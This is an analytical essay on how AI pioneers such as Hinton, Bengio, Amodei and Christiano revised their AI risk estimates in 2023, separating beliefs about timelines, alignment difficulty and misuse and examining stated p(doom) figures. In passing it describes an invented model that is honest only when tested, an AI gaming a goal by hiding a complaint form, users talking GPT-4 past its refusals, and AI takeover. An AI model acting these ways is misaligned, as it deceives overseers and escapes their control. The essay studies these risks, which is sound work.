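# What Changed in Experts' AI Risk Assessments in 2023: Reconstructing Beliefs from Public Statements

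## What happened in 2023, and which beliefs make up an AI risk assessment?

During 2023, several of the scientists who had built modern artificial intelligence said publicly that they had become much more worried about it. The best known were Geoffrey Hinton, who worked at Google, and Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with Yann LeCun of Meta for their work on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data that is used to build today's chatbots. Hinton and Bengio clearly changed their minds, but it is less clear which of their beliefs changed. An assessment of AI risk is a view of how likely AI is to do great harm and how great that harm would be. It rests on several separate beliefs, which were often mixed together in that year's interviews and essays.

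### The events

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 (History.com Editors, 2025). The company offered it free as a research preview and warned that it sometimes wrote plausible nonsense (OpenAI, 2022). A stronger model, GPT-4, followed on 14 March 2023 (Willison, 2023). OpenAI reported that GPT-4 passed a simulated US bar exam with a score around the top tenth of candidates, while GPT-3.5, the family of models behind the first ChatGPT, had scored around the bottom tenth.

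The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on laboratories to pause training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio signed it on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* from Mila, the institute he founded. Hinton did not sign. On 1 May, The New York Times published an interview in which he explained why he was leaving Google. He and Bengio then both signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released the statement on 30 May with its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). LeCun publicly disagreed with both the letter and the statement, as Bengio (2023) recounts in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*.

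Bengio testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July. His prepared text, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), is one of the fullest accounts of his views from that year. On 12 August he published *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), an essay on how he came to change his mind.

### Three beliefs

Timelines are a person's beliefs about when AI will match or exceed human abilities across most tasks, such as "more likely than not by 2040." They are separate from beliefs about whether the result will be good or bad, and many people with short timelines look forward to such AI.

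Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make a very capable AI pursue what its makers intend, given a fixed amount of time to work on it. Bengio explained the problem to the senators by comparing it to a contract. A contract can't cover every circumstance, so the other party can follow its letter without fulfilling its spirit. Similarly, an AI told to reduce the number of customer complaints might hide the complaint form. People who expect engineers to find a routine fix for such problems rate alignment difficulty low, while those who expect a more capable AI to find loopholes faster than people can close them rate it high.

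Alignment difficulty is defined for a fixed amount of time because otherwise every shortening of timelines would automatically count as a rise in difficulty, and the two could not be told apart. Bengio also told the senators that human-level AI within five years would be particularly worrying, because scientists and regulators would probably need longer than that to prepare. Someone can worry about that deadline while thinking alignment is exactly as hard as before.

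Ease of misuse is how easily people who want to do harm can use AI to do it. For example, a swindler who speaks no German can now send ten thousand letters in fluent German. Bengio gave the Senate a more serious example, an AI that learns from molecular biology data and can design medicines, but also chemical or biological weapons for a bad actor who asks. These harms happen because the AI does what its user wants, so a more obedient AI might well make the problem worse.

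Misuse ends in harm that some person chose. A failure of alignment can end, at worst, in loss of control, a catastrophe in which an AI system acts against human intentions and cannot be stopped. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, keep the two apart in much the same way: they file malicious use under one heading and loss of control under another, as a kind of malfunction. (The border is a little blurry. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse dangerous requests, and some users could still talk it round. When that happens the model is not doing what its makers intended, and misuse has also become easier.)

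Any one of these three beliefs can change without the other two changing. For example, suppose that in 2022 a hypothetical researcher, Ana, expects human-level AI around 2060. She thinks twenty years of serious work would be enough to align it, and that a chatbot helps a would-be poisoner about as much as a public library does.

Suppose that in 2023 Ana sees the bar exam results, decides that progress is much faster than she had thought, and moves her date from 2060 to 2035. She still thinks that the alignment work will take twenty years and that the chatbot is no better than the library. Only her timelines have changed, but she is much more frightened, because she now expects to have only twelve years for twenty years' work.

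Or suppose she keeps her date of 2060 and reads about an experiment (also invented) in which researchers tried to train a model to be honest, and the model learned to be honest only when it was being tested. She concludes that twenty years will not be enough and that even forty might not be. This raises only her estimate of alignment difficulty.

Or suppose she reads about a trial in which novices with a chatbot completed twice as many steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure as novices with a search engine. She stops comparing chatbots to a library. She has learned nothing about when human-level AI will arrive or how hard it will be to align, so she keeps her views on both.

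In all of these cases, Ana could truthfully tell a reporter that she is much more worried about AI than she was a year ago.

A single event can affect several beliefs, and in different directions. GPT-4's exam results were a reason to shorten one's timelines. But OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, which, taken alone, is a reason to think misuse had become harder. In the same announcement, OpenAI admitted that users could still get around the safeguards. So if an expert says that GPT-4 made them more worried, we can't tell from that statement which belief changed.

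### Four changes that look similar

One change is in how capable a person expects AI to become after it reaches human level, which is separate from when they expect it to reach that level. Two people can both expect human-level AI in 2040 but disagree about 2045, when one expects AI that works tirelessly with ordinary human talent and the other expects AI that outthinks every human institution. In the August essay, Bengio treated "what capabilities to expect" as a separate factor from when to expect them. Hinton seems to have changed his mind about capabilities. Hamilton's (2023) *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* summarizes an interview in which Hinton said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. The business school MIT Sloan reported from a conference that same week that he had long thought computer models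 less powerful than the brain.

Another such belief is how far companies and governments can be trusted. A company in a race may skip alignment work even if alignment is quite feasible, so a person who loses trust in the companies will think a catastrophe more likely without changing their view of the technology. The pause letter includes a complaint of this kind, about leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", and Bengio wrote that corporations and armies may skimp on safety because they are competing. Hinton's warnings of May 2023 fit this pattern less well, at least regarding his own employer. He called Google a "proper steward" of the technology, as Prakash (2023) reported in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*.

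The last two are salience, which is how much attention a person gives a belief, and willingness to speak publicly. Both are easy to confuse with belief. Suppose a woman whose house is on a flood plain has always put the chance of a flood at one in a hundred each year. Then the next street floods, and now she thinks about the risk every time it rains. She would still put the odds at one in a hundred, but the belief has become more salient. A year later she sells the house and tells the local newspaper that the street is unsafe, which she had avoided saying while she was looking for a buyer. Her willingness to speak has changed, but neighbours who read the paper will probably think she has only just discovered the danger.

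Salience was certainly part of what happened to Bengio. In 2019, before its publication, he read *Human Compatible*, a book on the control of advanced AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He followed the argument but kept "looking the other way", as he put it in the essay. Before 2023, he wrote, such thoughts had no "stronghold" on his conscious mind. He also reported that his estimates had changed, so salience can't explain everything, but because of it, the strength of his language is a poor guide to how much his beliefs changed.

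As for willingness to speak, Hinton wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google" (quoted in DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, 2023). The Inquirer's *Google AI pioneer says he quit to speak freely about technology’s ‘dangers’* (2023) also reports a change of belief, saying that he quit to speak freely after realizing that computers could become smarter than people far sooner than he had expected. Both are probably true, but the date of his resignation marks only when he became free to talk, so we can't use it to date his change of mind.

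Group statements raise the same problem. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organizers of the May statement wrote in its preamble that it can be difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to overcome this obstacle. If they were right, some signers had probably been worried for years, and counting the public warnings of 2023 would overstate how many people changed their minds that year.

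### Why it matters which belief changed

People who are worried for different reasons should want different things done. Someone whose timelines had shortened would want a six-month pause, because it gives everyone more time. A pause does very little about the misuse of chatbots that millions of people already have. Someone worried about misuse would want some of the other measures on the list Bengio gave the Senate, such as licences for people with access to the most capable systems, automatic screening of dangerous requests, and tighter control over biotechnology companies whose products could go into a weapon. For someone worried that alignment is difficult, the relevant measures on the list are safety research, independent audits, and a ban on powerful systems that nobody can show to be safe.

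The urgency also differs. In *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, a statement for a US advisory committee, Bengio (2023) put the direct threats from misuse one to three years away and listed loss of control separately.

This matching of worries to remedies is only rough. Preventing an AI from sending email or spending money, for example, would help against both criminals and a misaligned system. Sometimes the remedies conflict. Restricting the most dangerous systems to a few licensed laboratories makes sense if you are worried about misuse, but much less if you no longer trust the laboratories. Bengio warned that whoever controlled those laboratories might end up with a dangerous amount of power.

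Different evidence should also reverse each belief. If progress stalled for several years, that would be a reason to lengthen one's timelines, but it wouldn't make alignment any easier. A training method that kept working as models became more capable would be a reason to lower one's estimate of alignment difficulty. The most direct evidence about ease of misuse comes from what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an uplift study, in which researchers compare how well people do at a task with an AI and without it (with ordinary internet access, for example). If novices with the AI did no better at a dangerous task, someone who had become worried about misuse of that sort of system should become less worried, but someone whose timelines had shortened wouldn't need to revise them. So unless we know which belief changed in 2023, we can't say whether later news should have reassured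 the person.

### Before and after

An update is a change between two dates in how likely a person thinks a stated proposition is. To show that someone updated, you need their view of that same proposition at both dates.

Suppose Ana said in 2022 that there was a 20% chance that AI would match or exceed human abilities across most tasks by 2040, and in 2023 she said 60%. She updated by 40 percentage points. If we only have her 2023 estimate, we can't tell whether it rose, fell or stayed the same. If her 2022 estimate was 20% by 2040 and her 2023 estimate was 60% by 2050, she may not have updated, since a person can hold both views at once.

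In March 2023, Hinton told CBS that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and that he now thought it might be 20 years or less, as Prakash reported. In May, he told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", in a quote DW reprinted. Either he remembered his old view differently or he was answering a different question. His timelines got shorter on both accounts, but it would be wrong to measure the change by comparing the old estimate from one interview with the new estimate from the other. Both old estimates are also recollections from 2023, so a real baseline, meaning a dated record of what he believed before the supposed change, would have to come from an earlier year.

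Reporters can also alter the proposition. Bengio wrote in August that he now expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence, where he had once thought it would take decades to centuries. The following month, TIME gave the same range as his estimate for AI that outperforms humans at *all* tasks, which is a much stronger claim. Bengio gave no confidence level for "decades to centuries", so we can tell the direction of his update but not its exact size.

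Often experts don't mention an earlier view that we could compare with their current one. Hinton also told The New York Times that it was hard to see how to stop bad actors from using AI for bad things. That is a pessimistic statement about how easily AI can be misused, but we can't tell from the interview whether he would have said the same in 2015.

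## What does a stated probability of catastrophe reveal about the beliefs behind it?

Some of the experts who became more worried also publicly stated a probability of AI catastrophe. People in the field often call this figure p(doom), short for the probability of doom, though they don't agree on what "doom" means. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean human extinction, and others also include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society.

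A stated probability of catastrophe combines a person's beliefs about timelines, alignment and misuse. We can subtract an old figure from a new one to measure how much the overall estimate changed, but we usually can't work back from the figures to the separate beliefs.

### A simple formula

Call the chance of catastrophe R, and suppose it depends on three other chances. The first, a, is the chance that very capable AI arrives by a set date. The other two apply only if it does arrive: m is the chance of loss of control, and u is the chance that people misuse the AI catastrophically. Then

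R = a × [1 − (1 − m)(1 − u)]

If the AI arrives, humanity keeps control of it with probability 1 − m and avoids catastrophic misuse with probability 1 − u. Multiplying these gives the chance of avoiding both loss of control and misuse, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of at least one. Multiplying that by a gives the overall probability of catastrophe, because the formula assumes catastrophe can happen only if the AI arrives.

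Multiplying (1 − m) by (1 − u) assumes that the two dangers are independent once the AI has arrived, so learning that one catastrophe happened would not change the chance of the other. This is probably false, since careless companies would make both more likely. The assumption hardly matters when m is 20% and u is 10%. Independence gives a 28% chance of at least one catastrophe, and without it the chance could be anywhere from 20% (if misuse catastrophes happen only in worlds that also lose control) to 30% (if the two never happen together). But for a pessimist who puts both at 50%, the possible range is 50% to 100%.

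The formula also leaves out catastrophes from weaker AI, such as those caused by the near-term misuse Bengio warned about. But it is good enough to show what goes wrong when we try to infer beliefs from a total probability.

Ana, the invented researcher from earlier, in 2022 gave such AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2040. She also put the chance of loss of control at 20% and of catastrophic misuse at 10%, if such AI arrived. Her R is 0.2 × [1 − 0.8 × 0.9], or 5.6%.

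A year later she tells a reporter that her figure is now 16.8%, three times as high. She could have reached it by changing one estimate and leaving the rest alone. She might have raised a from 20% to 60% because she thinks the AI is more likely to arrive by 2040, m from 20% to about 82% because she has nearly given up on controlling it, or u from 10% to 80% because she expects terrorists to get hold of it. Many combinations of smaller changes would also give 16.8%, and the reporter would print the same number in every case.

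(These explanations aren't equally plausible. Plenty of people shortened their timelines after GPT-4, and it would be odd to go from 10% to 80% on misuse within a year. So timelines would be a sensible guess, but the guess would rest on what we know about 2023 and not on Ana's figure.)

We can infer more from a high figure than from a low one. R can't be larger than either a or the chance of catastrophe given arrival, so anyone who says 80% must put both at 80% or more. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. The quote appears in If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page that accompanies a book on the danger of superhuman AI. If his reasoning followed the formula, then by 2023 he was confident both that the AI would arrive and that catastrophe would follow. Two years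 earlier, he must have put at least one of those two chances below 45%, because two larger ones would multiply to more than 20%. We can't tell which one was that low, or whether both were.

### Dividing a change between two beliefs

Often more than one belief changes at once. Suppose Ana raises a from 20% to 60% and m from 20% to 40%, and leaves u at 10%. Her R is now 0.6 × [1 − 0.6 × 0.9], or 27.6%, which is 22 points higher than in 2022. How many of those points come from timelines?

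The share of the increase that we attribute to timelines depends on which change we count first. If we raise a first, R goes from 5.6% to 16.8%, so timelines account for 11.2 points, and raising m then adds the other 10.8. If we raise m first, R goes from 5.6% to 9.2%, because Ana still thinks the AI probably won't arrive in time, so a higher chance of losing control of it adds little to the total. Raising a then adds 18.4 points. Timelines therefore account for either about half of the increase or more than four fifths of it, though Ana's beliefs are the same in both cases.

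R can be pictured as the area of a rectangle whose width is a and whose length is the chance of catastrophe given arrival. Ana raises the width from 0.2 to 0.6 and the length from 0.28 to 0.46. The change in width alone would add 11.2 percentage points to R, and the change in length alone would add 3.6. The remaining 7.2 points are the new corner of the rectangle, which exists only because she changed both. If we count the changes one after the other, those 7.2 points are all attributed to the second.

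The usual compromise is to average over both orders, which splits the corner evenly. This attributes 14.8 points to timelines and 7.2 to control. The average is called the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who devised it to divide winnings among players who earn more together than apart. If Ana had also changed her mind about misuse, there would be six orders to average. The method favours neither belief, but it is only a bookkeeping rule, and it doesn't show that 14.8 points of Ana's fear are about timelines. It also requires a and m for both years, which hardly any expert has published.

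### Less time can mean less control

So far a and m have moved separately, but shorter timelines can raise m too, by leaving less time for safety work.

Suppose that in 2022 Ana thought that very capable AI, if it arrived by 2040, would arrive around 2038. That left sixteen years for safety work, which she thought would bring the chance of loss of control down to 20%. In 2023 she expects the AI around 2031, which leaves eight years, and she has always thought that eight years' work would leave the chance at 40%. Her m has therefore doubled, even though her estimate for sixteen years' work is still 20%. She hasn't changed her mind about alignment difficulty, so all 22 points come from timelines, and the split into 14.8 and 7.2 is wrong.

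Her colleague Ben gives the same values of a, m and u as she does in both years. But he still expects the AI to arrive near 2038 if it arrives by 2040. He raised m because he read about a failed experiment and decided that even sixteen years' work would leave a 40% chance. Ben has updated on alignment difficulty, and for him the split is reasonable. Even a complete list of both people's probabilities wouldn't show the difference. To find it, we would have to ask them both to assume the same number of years of work.

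(Shorter timelines could raise u in the same way, since biotechnology companies would have fewer years to tighten their controls.)

A stated probability of catastrophe depends partly on how much effort the expert expects people to make to prevent it. In 2023, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, put the chance that humans build AI systems that take over at 15%, given the precautions he expected people to take. He put it at about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid a takeover. So someone who stopped expecting AI companies to try could more than triple their estimate without learning anything new about alignment.

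A footnote in If Anyone Builds It makes a related objection to single figures. Some people have a high p(doom) because they think the world mostly can't prevent a catastrophe, and others because they think the world could but won't. If most people give high figures for the second reason but everyone assumes they mean the first, the figures could discourage work that would help. The footnote proposes giving several probabilities instead, each assuming a different response from society.

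### When the figure isn't a calculation

All of this assumes that a person has values for a, m and u in mind and multiplies them, but Hinton's figures suggest that he usually didn't.

In March 2023 an interviewer asked Geoffrey Hinton to put a number on the chances of AI wiping out humanity. He laughed and said it was somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent", then added that it was "not inconceivable" (*Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*). In May he refused again when Lazarus, a journalist from The Spectator, asked how likely it was that AI could wipe out billions of people. Lazarus pushed him for specifics, and Hinton offered what he called a very sloppy summary of Pascal: if you have two alternatives and very little understanding of what is going on, you should say 50 per cent (Lazarus, 2023, *The godfather of AI*).

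Philosophers call this rule the principle of indifference, and its drawback is that the answer depends on how you count the alternatives. Hinton counted two, catastrophe and no catastrophe. If he had counted loss of control, catastrophic misuse and neither, the rule would have given each a probability of one third, making the chance of catastrophe 67%.

The bigger problem is that anyone who knows very little would get the same answer from this rule, whatever they fear. By this reasoning, Hinton should have said 50% in 1990, so we can't use the figure to measure his belief before or after he changed his mind. His verbal statements are more useful. He told Lazarus that he had always more or less ignored the existential threat and now thought there was a "significant chance" of it, which at least shows that his concern grew.

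In June 2024 Hinton took questions at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and gave two figures in one answer. His own view was that the risk was more than 50%, but he didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. After taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he arrived at 10 to 20%. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes only the first half of this answer, while most newspapers have printed only the lower figure. Someone who saw both figures without the context could easily think Hinton had changed his mind.

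It is reasonable to lower your figure because sensible people disagree with you, but the result then partly reflects what those people believe. Suppose a man thinks the risk is 55%, his three friends each say 1%, and he reports the average of the four, 14.5%. If one friend then moves to 20%, the average rises to about 19%, although the man's own view of the risk hasn't changed. Even Hinton's higher figure may not be an ordinary estimate. In the same session he explained that he tended to be slightly depressive and thought nobody had a clue, which made 50% a good number. He had told The Spectator much the same a year earlier.

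At the end of December 2024, The Guardian reported that Hinton had shortened the odds of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years. Macao News (2024) wrote that he had "upped his previous prediction" of 10% to as much as 20%. The source was an interview on BBC Radio 4's Today programme, which *‘Godfather of AI’ Revises His Odds of AI Destroying Humanity* (2024) quotes. When the presenter asked whether his earlier estimate of 10% had changed, Hinton answered, "Not really, 10 to 20." The presenter pointed out that this was higher than before, and Hinton said "If anything," and added that we had never had to deal with things more intelligent than ourselves.

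The reports had some basis, since he half agreed that the figure was going up. But he first answered that it hadn't really changed, and he had given the same range in June. The "shortened odds" came from comparing the top of a range with a single earlier figure. It would be fairer to say that he repeated his estimate and perhaps leaned towards its upper end.

His timelines, meanwhile, were getting shorter. Macao News also reported that he said the technology was developing "much faster" than expected. In March 2023 he told CBS "20 years or less", but in a later CBS interview, summarized by Fortune, he said 10 years or less. Yet in September 2026 Axios still gave his figure as 10 to 20%.

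This could still be consistent. If he was already nearly sure in 2023 that such AI would arrive within thirty years, then a was already close to 1 for that period and shorter timelines could hardly raise it. But shorter timelines would also leave less time for safety work, which should have raised m unless good news about alignment offset this. More likely, he never recalculated. Axios quotes him telling CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess" and reporting a gut feeling. The steady figure therefore isn't evidence that his beliefs stayed the same.

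### Figures that leave out timelines

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has been more willing to give numbers. At a conference in July 2023, he divided the dangers of AI by when he expected them (Oreskovic, 2023, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*). He said bias and misinformation were already here. In a couple of years, as models got better at science and engineering, people would be able to "do very bad things" with them. In the long term, the models might act on their own and become hard to stop, with existential risk at the extreme. He clearly had separate beliefs about misuse and loss of control. But when the interviewer asked whether he was an optimist, he gave one figure for everything, saying that things would probably go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong.

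In October Amodei gave 10 to 25%, this time as the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as TheBlaze quotes him. He was speaking on The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), a podcast episode dated 6 October. According to CryptoRank, the figure covers both the AI itself malfunctioning and people or organizations misusing it. IBTimes UK reported it as the chance of AI "destroying the world", which is much worse than what he described. A war that killed a billion people would fit his description without destroying the world.

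The top of Amodei's range rose from 20% in July to 25% in October. But July's "go wrong" covers more outcomes than October's "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", so if anything the October figure should have been lower. He probably gave the same rough guess both times and rounded it differently.

Amodei told the podcast that the remaining 75 to 90% was the chance that "this technology is developed and everything goes fine." This and the chance of catastrophe add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for a future in which nobody develops the technology. He was either sure that someone would develop it or assuming so for the sake of the question. Either way, a is 1, and the formula simplifies to R = 1 − (1 − m)(1 − u). Amodei could therefore have shortened his timelines by ten years and given the same figure, unless he thought that the lost time would make the AI harder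 to control or misuse harder to prevent.

Two years later, an interviewer asked him for his p(doom) number. He said that he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). That leaves no probability for any outcome in between, so he can't have meant the two numbers very exactly. The change from "10 to 25" to 25 is therefore weak evidence that he had updated his estimate.

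The Irish Times (2026) quotes him as writing in January 2026 that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than it had been three years earlier. He could believe this without thinking catastrophe had become more probable. A patient is closer to a risky operation the night before it than a month before, though the odds of dying may be the same. The sentence fits shorter timelines, or just the passing of three years, at least as well as it fits a larger R.

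### Figures with visible parts

Bengio seems to have calculated his figure. In July 2023 he told the Australian broadcaster ABC that he "got around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", a quote that If Anyone Builds It reprints. ABC reported two of his inputs: a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a more than 50% chance that either AI or humans would turn the technology against humanity at scale.

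Multiplying these gives more than 25%, but he said about 20%. ABC described several inputs and named only these two, so there was probably at least one more. For example, he may have allowed for the chance that humanity would fend off an attack. If so, and if he multiplied only these three numbers, he gave the attack at most an 80% chance of succeeding, because 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 is 20%.

This makes Bengio's figure much more informative about timelines than Hinton's or Amodei's. We know his a and the ten-year period it covers, and this estimate fits the 5 to 20 years he gave the following month. Suppose, for illustration, that his old view of "decades to centuries" had meant a 5% chance within ten years. With his other inputs unchanged, his total would then have been 2%, so shorter timelines alone could have made it ten times as high.

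His figure doesn't show how likely he thought loss of control was compared with misuse, because he put "AI or humans themselves" into a single input. If that input is exactly 50%, someone who feared only rogue AI would put loss of control at 50% and misuse at zero, and someone who feared only criminals and armies would do the reverse. Someone who feared both equally would put each at about 29%, assuming the two are independent. All three would report the same 20%.

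We could make a decent estimate of Bengio's m and u if he had stated, along with his total, what share of the risk comes from misalignment. Jacob Hilton, another AI researcher, gave such a share when he told the research group AI Impacts that only around half of the existential risk from AI comes from misalignment, and that misuse and other things matter too.

People kept asking Christiano for one number, so in April 2023 he published a list of separate estimates. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. Of this, 15 percentage points were for takeover by systems that humans build themselves, and 7 were for cases where those systems stay under control but build smarter AI that later does not. He defined a takeover as a world governed by AI systems that neither share our values nor care much about helping us, which could happen without anyone dying.

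He separately estimated a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of someone building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He attributed 11 percentage points of that to a takeover and 9 to other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism.

The largest number on the list was 46%, the probability that humanity will have "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years. It is the sum of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death from other causes, and 15% for everything else, such as a permanent dystopia or people driving themselves crazy.

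If we treat the 22% as m and the 9% as a rough stand-in for u, the formula gives 1 − 0.78 × 0.91, or 29%. Christiano's own numbers add up to 31%, because he counted the 9% as additional and so didn't allow for any overlap. Assuming independence therefore lowers the result by only two points. A more serious problem is that the formula omits the remaining 15%, which is about a third of his total. In those futures, nobody has lost control of an AI and nobody need have meant any harm.

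The list also resolves an apparent contradiction between two press reports from 3 May. Bove (2023), in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, reported that Christiano saw a 10 to 20% chance of AI taking over with many or most humans dead, while The Independent reported that he saw a 50% chance of doom. The first figure fits his 11% for most people dying in a takeover, and the second fits his 46% for a ruined future of any kind.

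Christiano called his probabilities best guesses, told readers to treat them as having half a significant figure, and said that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having seen any new evidence. If he had said 33% in one interview and 66% in another, the difference would most likely have been this day-to-day variation. Most people who give a p(doom) have thought about the question far less than he had, and their figures are probably no steadier.

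### Outcome, time limit and condition

Before comparing two figures, we need to know what each one is a probability of, by when, and on what assumption.

| Who and when | Figure | Outcome | Time limit | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, May 2023 | 50% | AI wipes out humanity (the question was about billions of people) | None | What to say if you understand very little |
| Hinton, June 2024 | More than 50% | "Existential threat" | None | His own view |
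| Hinton, June 2024 | 10 to 20% | "Existential threat" | None | After weighing other people's views |
| Hinton, December 2024 | 10 to 20% | AI wipes out humanity | 30 years | None stated |
| Bengio, July 2023 | About 20% | It "turns out catastrophic" | Ten years for human-level AI, none for the catastrophe | None, since the chance of arrival is part of the figure |
| Amodei, July 2023 | 10 to 20% | "This will go wrong" | None | None stated |
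| Amodei, October 2023 | 10 to 25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization | None | Apparently that someone develops the technology |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None stated |
| Christiano, April 2023 | 22% | AI takeover | Nearly all of it within ten years of powerful AI | People make realistic efforts to prevent it |
| Christiano, April 2023 | 20% | Most humans die | Ten years from powerful AI | The same |
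| Christiano, April 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly ruins its future | Ten years from powerful AI | The same |

Christiano's ten-year period starts when someone builds the AI, whether in 2030 or 2090, so his estimates, like Amodei's October figure, give no information about timelines. Hinton's thirty-year period, by contrast, starts on the day of the interview. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* repeats this limit, giving his 10 to 20% as the chance of human extinction within the next three decades, but when Hinton explained at METR how he had arrived at the range, he mentioned no period.

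No two of these people were answering the same question, so it makes little sense to rank them by how worried they are. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) set a number of people's figures side by side in March 2023, from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to more than 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger. Christiano appears there at 10 to 20%, well below the forecaster Eli Lifland at 35%. With the 46% that he published a month later, he would have come out above Lifland. (The list does note that one of its figures, 50% for Holden Karnofsky, answers only a "somewhat related question".)

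When people repeat a figure, its condition is the easiest part to lose. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Christiano joined OpenAI's board and wrote that "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", he expected humanity to lose control of it permanently. This statement is about what happens if safety work falls short, whereas his 22% from 2023 allowed for all the safety work he thought people would do. Without the condition, the new statement would look like a large increase, because expecting something normally means thinking it more likely than not. His closest estimate from 2023 was 50% for a world that makes no effort, which still isn't quite the same condition. He may have become more pessimistic in those three years, but we can't tell from these statements.

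The same Axios article reports a figure that is much easier to use. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team working on alignment at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. His estimate has a clear outcome and time limit, and we don't have to guess whether he was assuming that the AI would arrive, because the remaining probability includes the possibility that it doesn't. If he had also given a ten-year estimate in 2022, we could tell whether his overall estimate had risen, but not which of his beliefs had raised it.

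## How can updates on timelines, alignment and misuse be separated?

We can't tell from a single probability which belief changed, so we have to go through what the person said about timelines, alignment and misuse separately. This requires a spreadsheet to record the statements and a second person to read the same texts.

So far we have known what Ana thinks because we invented her. Suppose now that we know only her public statements and want to work out which of her beliefs changed in 2023.

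### Building the record

It's best to start with recordings, transcripts and Ana's own writing, and to note the date she spoke, which can be months before a podcast or book comes out. News reports can help find the originals but shouldn't replace them, as we saw when newspapers reported Hinton's "Not really" as shortened odds.

Recording the interviewer's question next to each answer helps show why an expert mentioned a particular risk. If a presenter asks about terrorists and the expert says that they worry her, she may be talking about them only because he asked.

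The search should also cover the years before 2023 as thoroughly as 2023 itself. Searching for Ana's name and "AI danger" will mostly find interviews in which she sounds worried. Her baseline is more likely to be in a routine source, such as the last ten minutes of a conference panel.

Suppose we find three records of one expert's views. In 2018 she wrote on her blog that keeping advanced AI under control looked like "ordinary engineering". Asked on a panel in 2021 when machines would match people at most tasks, she said not before 2060. In June 2023 a radio presenter asked whether she was frightened. "Yes," she said. "I used to think this was decades away, and I no longer do. We have no idea how to control something smarter than we are. And I can't see how you'd keep it out of the hands of the next dictator."

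The next step is to split the radio answer into single propositions. The "yes" is about fear, so it doesn't belong to any of the three beliefs. The rest contains one claim about timelines, one about alignment and one about misuse. For each belief we enter what she thought before, what she thought after, and how good the evidence is. From strongest to weakest, the grades are:

1. An explicit before-and-after statement with an older record that confirms it. Ana says that she used to think human-level AI was decades away, and the 2021 recording agrees.
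2. An explicit before-and-after statement alone. If nobody had recorded the panel, we would have only her word for what she used to think, and people misremember their old opinions.
3. An "after" statement that we compare with an older record ourselves. Ana never says that she changed her mind about control, but the blog post and the interview sound very different.
4. Emphasis alone. She raises a danger first, or often, or in a grave voice.

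The order of the middle two is debatable. A blog post from 2018 doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But Ana may have been writing about warehouse robots then, whereas in 2023 she was talking about machines smarter than people, so she could have held both views all along. When she says that she changed her mind, she is at least comparing two views on the same subject. If she had answered an identically worded survey question in both years, however, her answers would be better evidence than an unsupported recollection.

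| Belief | Before | After | Grade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Not before 2060 (2021) | No longer decades away | 1 | Shorter |
| Alignment difficulty | "Ordinary engineering" (2018) | "No idea how to control" it | 3 | Probably harder |
| Ease of misuse | Nothing found | Can't see how to keep it from a dictator | 4 | Unknown |

A second reason the alignment result is only probable is that Ana may have meant there is no longer enough time to learn how to control such a machine. In that case, the change is in her timelines. We could check whether she mentions a deadline whenever she talks about control.

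"Unknown" is a valid result, distinct from "unchanged". To enter "unchanged", we would need a record of Ana saying the same thing about misuse at both dates. If we fill the cell with a guess, someone will later quote the guess as a finding.

### How much a single remark can tell us

The grades rank the evidence, but they don't measure how much a remark should change our beliefs. To estimate that, we write down the rival explanations of the remark and what each predicts Ana would say.

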